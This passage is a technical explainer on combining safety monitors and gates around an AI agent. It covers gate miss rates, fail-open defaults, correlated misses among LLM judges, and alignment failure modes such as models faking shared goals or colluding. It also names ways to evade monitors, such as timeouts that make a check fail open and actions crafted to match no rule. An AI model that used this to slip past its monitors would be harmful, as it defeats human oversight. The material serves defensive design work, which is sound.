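In Brady's example, an outgoing email contains internal web addresses and technical terms. Its five feature scores add up to 64 out of 125, or 0.51, just above the email agent's rejection threshold of 0.50. But an email that exposes a password and has no other problems would score 5 × 5 on one feature and zero on the other four, so D′ = 25/125 = 0.20, and the email would pass. Springdrift prevents this with separate fixed rules that block credentials in emails. The invoice company should likewise stop any payment with an unconfirmed account number, whatever the other scores are.

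The fourth option is a cheap check that calls a costly one. Claude Code's gate first produces a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only if the answer is to block does the same model consider the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic reports these results:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
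| 52 real actions beyond the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage can clear an action but can't add a block, so this is a form of the all-must-agree rule. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the real harmful actions that the fast stage had caught (calculated from the published rates). The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions were ones that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A gate for the invoice agent could make the same mistake by treating "pay this week's invoices" as permission to change a supplier's bank details.

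Springdrift's second stage, by contrast, can make a verdict stricter but can't clear a false alarm. An action with a default score below 0.35 passes. A score of 0.35 or more brings in fixed rules based on principles that the operator has written down. These rules require a revision, or a rejection if the score is at least 0.55. Brady tested the rules on all 7,056 pairs of possible principles and found no contradictions, but this doesn't show whether the scores are right.

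In both designs, the resource-intensive check never examines what the lightweight check allows. The lightweight check therefore needs a very low miss rate, even if it raises many false alarms.

### How false alarms add up

If any component may block, false alarms accumulate over a session. With five components that each have a 1% false-alarm rate per action and make independent errors, a harmless action passes all five with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The pipeline therefore stops 4.9% of harmless actions. In a session of 50 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

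1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

Even in a six-step invoice session, it would be 26%.

Correlation between false alarms reduces these figures. If all five components flag exactly the same harmless actions, the rate falls to 1% per action and 39% for 50 independent actions. If the false alarms also cluster in a few unusual sessions, as few as 1% of sessions can be affected. If instead no two components ever flag the same harmless action, the rate per action rises to 5%.

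In Liu's test, PIGuard raised at least one false alarm in 59.8% of tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 results each. If every task had that many results and errors were independent, PIGuard's false-alarm rate per result would have produced at least one false alarm in about 70% of tasks. The difference may be due to errors clustering in the same tasks, but the uneven lengths of the tasks could also explain it.

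If five independent components check every action in a 50-action session, each can flag only about one harmless action in 4,900 to keep the share of sessions with a false alarm below 5%. It is usually easier to run fewer checks or make each false alarm less disruptive. In Claude Code, the agent is told why a call was blocked and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three consecutive denials or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about 18% of sessions with 50 checked calls would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent, but most of these would only make the agent retry.

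Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a gate misses 17% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%. The real figure is probably lower, since a gate will often give similar attempts the same result and the agent has instructions not to look for a way around the block. The company should not allow automatic retries of a blocked payment.

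### Failing open and failing closed

When a component crashes, times out or returns something unusable, the pipeline can either fail open, which lets the action go ahead, or fail closed, in which case the harness stops the action. Let u be the share of actions for which a component is unavailable, and assume that this is unrelated to whether an action is harmful. Failing open raises the component's miss rate from m to m + u(1 − m), while failing closed raises its false-alarm rate from f to f + u(1 − f). With illustrative values of u = 2%, m = 5% and f = 1%, failing open gives a miss rate of 6.9%, and failing closed gives a false-alarm rate of 3.0%.

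These averages can greatly understate the problem when someone is trying to defeat the check. If a long attachment makes the scanner exceed its time limit, an attacker can add one to a malicious email to keep the scanner from finishing.

Software may fail open without the operator realizing it. According to the *Quickstart* for OpenAI's Guardrails library, the library by default reports that a check did not trigger if the check fails to run, for example because the configuration contains an invalid model name. A typo could therefore permanently disable a check while its output still looked like a clean result. The documentation calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", and the library also has a strict mode that raises an error instead. OpenAI's guidance on agents for authorized cybersecurity work recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

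Springdrift deliberately fails open in one place. Its canary probes put random tokens into a prompt and test whether the model follows planted instructions or leaks a token. If a probe's call to the model fails, Springdrift treats the probe as inconclusive and continues with its other checks. After three consecutive failures, it alerts the operator. This keeps the agent working during brief outages, which matters because the system logged 714 language-model timeouts in 23 days, though that total covers all types of call, not only probes.

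The alert can also miss a long period of partial failure. If 10% of probes fail at random, it takes about 1,110 probes on average to get three consecutive failures. By then, about 111 inputs will have gone through without a completed probe. An alert based on the failure rate over the last hundred probes would detect the problem much sooner. Springdrift still runs its tool gate on every call, but that gate also depends on a language model, so the same outage could affect both the probes and the gate.

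Springdrift also shows the harm a gate can do by blocking too much. On 5 April 2026, an integration bug made the output gate reject every response, including one-word acknowledgements. The agent could do its work but could not deliver it until the operator fixed the bug. All this evidence comes from one installation with one operator, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere.

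### Faults between working components

The invoice pipeline could have any of these faults even if each component passed its own tests. The last column lists what staff could find in the event record.

| Fault | Cause | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| A sanitizer removes evidence | It deletes invisible characters before the scanner searches for them | The scanned text differs from the original, and the scanner's alarms fall sharply |
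| Scores on different scales are compared | The harness takes the higher of a scanner score from 0 to 1 and a drift score measured in standard errors | The drift detector decides nearly every case |
| A gate runs after the side effect | The harness starts the gate and the payment together | The payment has a lower event number than the verdict |
| A timeout fails open | The code treats a missing verdict as "allow" | A payment has no verdict, or the check lasted exactly as long as its time limit |
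| A retry acts twice | `schedule_payment` times out after the bank has accepted the request | One invoice has two payment attempts and two bank references |
| A component obeys text meant for the agent | An LLM judge receives the email, which includes an instruction to approve the payment | The verdict changes when staff remove that sentence and run the judge again |
| Two components give contradictory orders | The scanner tells the agent to continue without the email, while the provenance check tells it to wait for a clerk | The agent continues while a review is open |

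The scanner should receive the original text, before the sanitizer runs. The company can make scores from different components comparable by measuring how often harmless sessions reach each score. If 1% of harmless sessions score at least 0.9 on the scanner and 1% score at least 3 on the drift detector, those two thresholds have the same false-alarm rate, though not necessarily the same chance of harm.

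To make a retry safe, the harness should give each invoice payment a unique identifier and send it with every attempt. Accounting software that supports such identifiers can then recognize the second request and return the result of the first. When orders contradict each other, the harness can rank the verdicts from strictest to mildest (block, review, warn, allow) and follow the strictest one. It must also stop the agent from acting on the milder instruction.

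Confusion about who wrote a message can arise inside the harness too. Brady describes a Springdrift tool that let a subordinate agent ask the operator a question. The tool put the question into the channel that carried the operator's messages, so the main agent treated it as a request from the operator. Brady fixed this by making subordinate agents return their results in a separate, structured form.

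### An audit of the code around an agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how often this kind of code has flaws. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, they examined the source code that builds prompts, interprets the model's replies, loads add-ons, calls tools and checks permissions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. They argue that safe components offer little protection if this code undermines them, for instance by deleting the model's refusal or running an add-on's setup code before the permission check.

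They collected 602 security advisories that the project had published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of them. The flaws included 77 authorization bypasses, 31 cases where a file path could lead outside its permitted folder, and 30 cases where an attacker could inject a command. Ten were time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which something can change between a check and the action that relies on it, as if a clerk approved one account number and the agent paid another.

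Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search code for patterns of mistakes. They developed the rules on 229 older advisories and tested them once on 217 newer ones.

| Program | Advisories detected with standard rules | With added agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement carried over to advisories that the researchers had not used to write the rules, but detection was scored leniently. An advisory counted as detected if a program flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the problem, even if the warning concerned a different line. The benchmark also had no safe code for comparison. When the researchers ran the expanded rule sets on the current version of OpenClaw, each program produced more than 3,400 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each program, and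 only three in each sample (12%) matched the mistake that the rule described.

The advisories are good evidence that the code around an agent can contain many serious flaws, since 146 of the 446 were rated high or critical. But they all come from one project, and they don't show how often a flaw disables a safety component. The rules also work best on mistakes with a recognizable form. For example, a rule that searches for missing permission checks would not detect that the company has trusted the wrong source.

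### Joining monitors written in different languages

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, software for connecting monitors that use different kinds of specification. In its main example, an agent that repairs computer systems collects diagnostic information, saves a checkpoint, applies a repair and sends a report. One monitor uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. The other is a Python program that checks where the report is going and whether it contains a secret.

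AgenticRV first converts each message or tool call into an event in a common format. It then prepares a separate input for each monitor. The temporal monitor receives true-or-false values, such as whether someone has approved a repair, while the Python monitor receives a report's text and destination. Each monitor returns a verdict in its own terms, which AgenticRV translates into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. A decision rule then combines the verdicts. The rule can let any rejection block the action, require unanimity, or follow an order of priority. AgenticRV enforces the decision while it can still block the action.

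Translating each component's score into one of four verdicts avoids comparing incompatible scores, but it discards the strength of each warning. Two weak warnings therefore cannot add up to a strong one unless a component combines them before translation.

Ferrando gives a precise condition for whether a monitor has enough information. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories, obs(τ) what the monitor receives from a history, and b(τ) the correct answer. The monitor can always give the correct answer only if

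obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

The provenance check with plain-text notes fails this condition, because an honest change of bank and a fraudulent one give it the same input.

Filtering events can also change a rule's meaning. The temporal monitor allows a repair only if the approval came at most six monitor steps earlier and the checkpoint at most three. Removing diagnostic events to reduce traffic leaves fewer steps between the approval and the repair, so an old approval can appear recent.

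Another distinction is between an attempted action and a completed one. Suppose the agent requests a repair without approval and the gate blocks it. If the monitor records the attempt as a permanent violation and the gate blocks whenever a violation exists, it will block every later repair, even an approved one. Ferrando's gate instead evaluates the current request, while the log keeps the earlier attempt.

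Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate, and the system must check and carry out actions one at a time. The gate must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection or failure must stop the action. An invoice pipeline that fails open, or that lets one payment route bypass the gate, does not meet these conditions.

To test the two monitors together, Ferrando scripted seven action sequences rather than having a language model choose the actions. The sequences contained 34 tool requests, six of which were unsafe.

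| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Python monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Each monitor alone stopped four of the six unsafe requests. The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly classified as safe. The Python monitor missed one repair with no approval and another with an outdated one. Together they stopped all six, but Ferrando had designed the sequences to include cases that only one of the monitors could catch. The experiment shows that two such monitors can complement each other, but not how often they would in practice.

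A second test kept both monitors active and varied the temporal monitor's input. It used eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With complete input, the pipeline made no errors. When Ferrando removed the label that linked each approval to a particular incident, one unsafe report went out because approval for one incident appeared to cover another. When the monitor received the reporting events but not the approvals, it blocked both safe requests. A fault in the connection can therefore cause misses or false alarms even when the monitor itself is unchanged.

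Ferrando also ran the agent with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, once in each of four prepared scenarios. The monitor blocked a repair without approval, a repair with outdated approval and a report containing a secret, and it allowed the safe sequence. The software limited the model to actions that made sense at each point, and a scripted version without a model produced the same four sequences. The runs demonstrate that the connections work with a model attached, but they can't establish how often a model would attempt something unsafe or how often the monitors would stop it.

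The connecting code added little delay. A guarded tool call took about 0.87 milliseconds longer with eight monitors that answered immediately than with none. Real monitors are slower, especially LLM judges, so the company's main concern should be how long its detectors take to run.

### The invoice agent's decision table

In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says an agent becomes nearly useless during incidents if it needs human approval for every action that touches a live system. He recommends stricter checks for actions that are harder to undo. His company has a commercial interest in such controls, but the advice suits the invoice agent, which can look up suppliers freely but needs firm limits on where it sends money.

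The following table is one way to connect the components. The harness follows the strictest verdict, and the two-day limit is illustrative.

| Part | When it runs | If it raises an alarm | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection scanner | After `read_email`, before the model receives the text | The harness withholds the email and sends the invoice to a clerk | The harness withholds the email and tries again later, while other invoices continue |
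| Provenance check | Before `change_bank_details` | The harness holds the change and that invoice's payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier | The harness holds all changes of bank details and the payments that depend on them |
| Confirmation gate | Before `schedule_payment` and again on the due date | The harness blocks the payment | The harness blocks the payment |
| Drift detector | After the session | A clerk reviews the session before the due date | The harness marks the session as unchecked and tries again; two days before the due date, a clerk takes over |
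| Event record | Throughout the session | It gives no verdict | The harness stops `save_note`, `change_bank_details` and `schedule_payment` |
| Clerk | When a part requests a review | The clerk rejects the change or payment | The harness alerts a second clerk and makes no payment without an answer |

In the fraudulent session, the provenance check finds that the new account number came from an outside email and holds the change. Holding the payment as well protects honest suppliers who have changed accounts. Otherwise the agent could pay the old account, which still has a valid confirmation but may already be closed.

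This arrangement also reduces false alarms, because each component runs only where it has useful information. In a session with one email, the scanner and the drift detector each run once. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate per check and their errors are independent, about 2% of benign sessions trigger a false alarm, compared with 26% if five such components each checked all six steps. The provenance check and the confirmation gate follow fixed rules, so they add delays mainly when a supplier really has changed banks and nobody has confirmed it yet.

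The drift detector can run after the session only because the money does not leave until the due date and a clerk can still cancel the payment. If the company switched to instant payments, it would have to run the detector before `schedule_payment` and accept the extra delay.

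## Measuring whether the components miss the same cases

The joint miss rate of 0.8% calculated above, for three components that each miss 20% of harmful actions, assumes that their errors are independent. To check that assumption, the invoice company has to run its components on the same cases and record which cases each component misses.

### From solo miss rates to a joint miss rate

A component's solo miss rate is the share of harmful cases it misses when tested alone, and the joint miss rate is the share that every component misses. For two components with solo miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ only if the second component is as likely to catch a harmful case that the first one misses as one that the first one catches.

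To see what happens otherwise, let X₁ equal 1 for each harmful case the first component misses and 0 for each case it catches, and define X₂ the same way for the second. The average of X₁ is p₁ and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both components miss, so its average is the joint miss rate J. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is therefore J − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation φ, and rearranging gives

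J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose component A misses 10% of fraudulent sessions and component B misses 20% (illustrative). If φ = 0, then J = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If φ = 0.4, then J = 0.02 + 0.4 × √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.068. For 1,000 fraudulent sessions, the counts are:

| Result | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 20 | 68 |
| Only A misses | 80 | 32 |
| Only B misses | 180 | 132 |
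| Neither misses | 720 | 768 |

Separate test reports would give miss rates of 10% for A and 20% for B in both situations, but B catches 80 of A's 100 misses in the first and only 32 in the second.

A φ of 0.4 is also larger than it may look. Both components cannot miss more than the 100 sessions that A misses, so J is at most 0.10, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.67. In general, if p₁ ≤ p₂, the maximum is

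φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

For pairs with very different solo rates, φ/φ_max is therefore a fairer comparison than φ.

With three or more components, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them miss, so the company has to count those cases directly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), found that estimates of how often all the defences miss were too low when built from separate measurements, whenever there was enough data to tell.

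### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

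They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they had checked much more thoroughly. The programs were very reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, whereas independent errors would have produced about 126 such cases (calculated from the published test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

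The common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Their result means that multiplying the versions' failure rates can greatly overstate the benefit of using several versions. Knight and Leveson caution that this does not make multiple versions useless, and that they tested only one fairly small problem.

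Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs can fail together even if their developers share nothing but the task. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that developers might write for a task that fail on input x. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

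The first term on the right is the prediction from multiplying the components' miss rates. The second is positive unless nearly every input is equally difficult, so failures are independent only in that case.

The same calculation works for two fraud detectors of the same kind. As an illustration, suppose 90% of frauds are easy and each detector misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each misses 55% of those. Each detector alone then misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3% of frauds, more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. The correlation, φ = 0.25, comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard cases, so a test set with a different mix would give a different φ for the same two detectors.

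Detectors that use different methods may find different cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to pairs such as a model that writes code and another that tests it. For two detectors with difficulties θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), the corresponding formula is

J = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If the second detector in the example missed 10% of both easy and hard frauds, the covariance would be zero and the joint miss rate would be 1%. If it did best on the frauds that the first detector missed most often, the joint rate would be lower still. This is the main theoretical reason to combine different kinds of component. Ghanem also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failures.

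### Rules and LLM judges on 1,119 agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest evidence for agent monitors. Yang collected 1,119 labeled proposed agent actions, of which a monitor should block 560 and allow 379. The other 180 deserved only a warning, and Yang left them out of both error rates. Five components gave verdicts on the text of each action: a rule layer of 174 regular expressions and four LLM judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Nobody adapted the harmful actions to get past the components.

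The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions. Yang observed that both missed 1.3%, or seven actions. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so the expected joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus was 1.1%. Their observed joint miss rate was 5.2%, or 29 actions, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.43.

To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent components, all with the same miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The common miss rate g is the geometric mean of the solo rates, which for two components is √(p₁p₂). Since n independent components would jointly miss gⁿ of the cases,

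n = ln J / ln g.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions, so g = 59/560. Both missed the same 29 actions, so n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) ≈ 1.32. Together, the two judges were equivalent to about one and a third independent judges with the same miss rate.

The lowest possible value of n, or its floor, occurs when the overlap is complete, meaning that the other components also miss every case the most accurate one misses. J then equals the smallest solo miss rate, so the floor is ln(min pᵢ) / ln g. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, because their solo miss rates are equal, and about 1.18 for the illustrative components that miss 10% and 20%. Because the floor varies, a reader needs it to tell how much of n comes from components catching different cases.

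The components could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. A review counts as a catch in the figures so far, but as a miss in the next table.

| Components | Harmful actions missed by all, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Two Anthropic judges | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
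| GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic judge | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On this count, the rule layer with any single judge missed fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. The value in the last row is rough because it depends on only two joint misses.

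### A better component that added nothing

A component can improve on its own test without improving the pipeline. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which reduced the layer's miss rate when used alone from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting reviews as misses). For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang also counted how many of the judges' joint misses the rule layer caught. The original layer caught between 17 and 28, depending on the set, and the layer with the new pack caught the same ones.

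Nearly all the actions that the pack newly caught came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The rule layer's miss rate fell, so multiplying the solo miss rates would have predicted a better pipeline, but the joint misses did not change. A better solo score is therefore not enough to justify adding a component. This was only one pack, tested mostly on one collection, so it does not show that new rules are usually redundant.

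A weak component can also catch cases that more accurate ones miss. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, but it caught two or three that each set of three judges had missed. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13, even though all the judges were far more accurate than the blocklist.

Yang's results show no clear gain from taking the second judge from another vendor. GPT-5.5 overlapped slightly less with the Anthropic judges than they did with each other, but Yang had no record of its exact version or settings. So Yang also tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections and recorded which version gave each verdict. Paired with each of the four other judges, the DeepSeek model gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as two Anthropic judges.

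Ghanem offers a plausible explanation. Models from different vendors may still learn from much of the same public text, and developers may give them the same instructions and sources. Two companies can also build their monitors on the same underlying model. Ghanem therefore argues that a team should measure independence for each pair of components instead of inferring it from who supplied them. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

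### How far the result carries over

Yang's result is a reason for the invoice company to try a rule before a second judge, but it doesn't provide a correlation that the company can use in its own calculations. Yang wrote the rule layer and drew all three collections from the same project. One collection had been used to tune the rules, and the developers had patched the rules after failures on another. On those two, the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the third, which covered cloud permissions, databases and other areas that the default rules didn't target, it missed 52.9%. A component with that miss rate would miss about half of the cases its partner misses, even if their errors were independent.

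Finding no significant correlation is also weaker than showing that there is none. Yang tried to show independence with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one component misses an action when the other misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. A ratio of 1 means no association. Yang had decided in advance to accept independence only if the data placed the ratio between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge met this criterion. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a second test, which required only that φ be below 0.30. But a pair of judges that clearly did miss the same actions also passed, so Yang rejected the test.

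The data do not show why the judges missed the same actions. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other components missed it. Shared difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the joint misses beyond those predicted by multiplying miss rates, depending on which components contributed to the score and how Yang counted reviews. The remainder could come from similar training or from difficulty that the score failed to measure. Yang also found that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than ordinary commands did, although the comparison involved very few joint misses.

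Rule-judge pairs and judge-judge pairs differed less in their overlap on another team's collection of risky shell commands. Of the 558 commands Yang used, all labelled harmful, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means as much overlap as the solo rates allow and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections, and pairs of judges scored 0.08 to 0.33. On the other team's commands, the ranges were 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer still overlapped less with the judges than they did with each other, but it was only about halfway to independence. Shared difficulty accounted for most of its overlap, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

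An attacker who knows the rules could make the overlap worse by writing an action that matches none of them and then trying to fool the judge. Yang's figures come from fixed collections, so they do not measure protection against such an attacker.

All the deterministic checks in the study were regular expressions. The invoice pipeline's confirmation gate instead compares an account number with a clerk's form. It should miss different frauds from those an LLM judge misses, but this expectation is based on how the gate works, not on Yang's data.

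### Does a review count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than the rule layer (3) or the Anthropic judges (between 2 and 17). Whether a review counts as a catch changed five of Yang's results:

| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4%, far below the other judges | 9.8%, only just below Opus's 10.9% |
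| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 caught that the Anthropic judges had all missed | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though in some the result only became stronger or weaker. In each case, counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. This choice also changes the comparison between one judge with rules and four judges without them. The four judges jointly missed 19 actions when reviews counted as misses, but five when reviews counted as catches.

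The right choice depends on what happens after a review. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so neither column describes a complete system. In the invoice pipeline, a review holds the payment until a clerk answers. If clerks wrongly approved a share c of the harmful actions sent to them, a judge like GPT-5.5 and the clerks together would let through 8 + 47c of Yang's 560 actions. If c were 20%, for illustration, that would be about 17 actions, or 3.1%. The company can estimate c by including some test frauds among the cases that clerks review. Until then, it should report both counts.

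### Which model gave the verdict?

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches. For 50 of these batches, the verdicts came from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In 36 of the 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that named the model. Yang had planned to use only the verdicts from the more common version if this happened, but that would have left 279 harmful actions to analyse, so Yang kept the verdicts from both.

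The substitutions were also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the collection the rules didn't cover, but only 32% in the one used to tune the rules. Any difference in the judge's miss rates between the two collections could therefore partly reflect a difference between the two models. The invoice company's event record already includes the model version named in each response, so the company could detect substitutions and analyse each model's verdicts separately.

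Yang also repeated the test with a fixed version for each Anthropic judge. The judges' solo miss rates changed a lot. Counting reviews as catches, Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. The pattern of overlap was more stable, at least in this study. With reviews counted as misses, a rule layer and a judge still gave more equivalent layers (1.88 to 2.18) than two judges did (1.20 to 1.37).

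### Shared failure modes in AI alignment

Researchers have asked the same question about alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system itself behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 0.1. A company that relies on several techniques therefore needs to know whether the same circumstances would defeat all of them.

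There is no test set for the future AI systems that Dung and Mai are concerned about, so they compare failure modes instead. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They assess seven techniques against seven such conditions and find that three methods that fit easily into current training share most of their failure modes:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs
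- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates them
- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

By their assessment, all three methods could fail if AI capabilities advance very far or suddenly, or if a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. They could also fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, if training generalizes in dangerous ways, or if training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour. The second and third methods could also fail if AI systems collude. Combining the three would therefore not protect against many of these conditions.

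Other combinations look better in theory. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai clearly mark only one of the seven conditions in their table, dangerous generalization, as a problem for both techniques. They recommend studying whether developers can use the two together.

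Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Its entries are judgements that other researchers could dispute, and some are inconsistent. Their table marks iterated amplification, in which a human breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, a shared failure mode does not determine φ, because two techniques may both become less reliable under the same condition but fail on different cases. The analysis is a good way to find combinations that need testing, but it can't replace measuring how often the techniques fail together.

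The invoice company can make a similar comparison before it has any test frauds. A scanner and an LLM judge might both do badly on Polish emails, while the confirmation gate compares account numbers, so the language doesn't affect it. If the scanner and judge also run on the same provider's service, one outage could stop both. Components that share several such conditions are poor choices for covering each other's misses.

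### Choosing the next component

The company should choose its next component by what it adds to the existing pipeline:

1. Collect fraudulent and honest sessions that resemble the company's real work. Set some aside for a final check.
2. Run the current pipeline on the rest and list the frauds it misses.
3. Compare what each candidate relies on with what the current components rely on, and give priority to candidates that use different information or methods.
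4. Fix each candidate's threshold, run it on the same sessions, and count how many of the listed frauds it catches. Record the model version for every verdict, and count reviews both ways.
5. Count how many honest sessions the candidate stops that the pipeline would otherwise have let through.
6. Choose the candidate whose extra catches best justify its extra false alarms, delay and cost. Then repeat the measurement on the sessions set aside.

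In this illustrative case, the current pipeline misses 40 of 400 frauds and the company is considering two additions:

| Candidate | Solo miss rate | Of the 40 missed frauds, caught | Extra false alarms in 1,000 honest sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second LLM judge | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| A rule that compares account numbers with the supplier's record | 45% | 25 | 30 |

The judge is much better on its own, but the rule adds about four times as many catches. The rule also stops 22 more honest sessions per thousand, mostly because suppliers have changed banks. If a clerk can resolve each of these with one phone call, the rule is probably the better choice. The final check needs new sessions because the number of catches is small enough to vary by chance, and the best of several candidates tends to look better than it is.

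The company also has to count false alarms directly, because their overlap can differ from the overlap in misses. In Yang's study, the misses of the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge were not significantly correlated. But each raised 17 false alarms on the same 246 harmless actions, and six of those actions were flagged by both. Independent errors would have produced about one shared false alarm. Adding the judge to the rule layer would have stopped 11 more harmless actions rather than 17.

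The number of frauds in the test limits what the company can conclude. If a pipeline misses none of n independent test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer paired with any one judge missed none of 129 harmful actions, so the joint miss rate could still be up to about 2.3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 300 independent frauds with no joint misses. Three hundred copies of one fraudulent invoice with different supplier names would not be enough, because a pipeline that catches the first copy will probably catch the rest.

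## Testing the assembled pipeline from end to end

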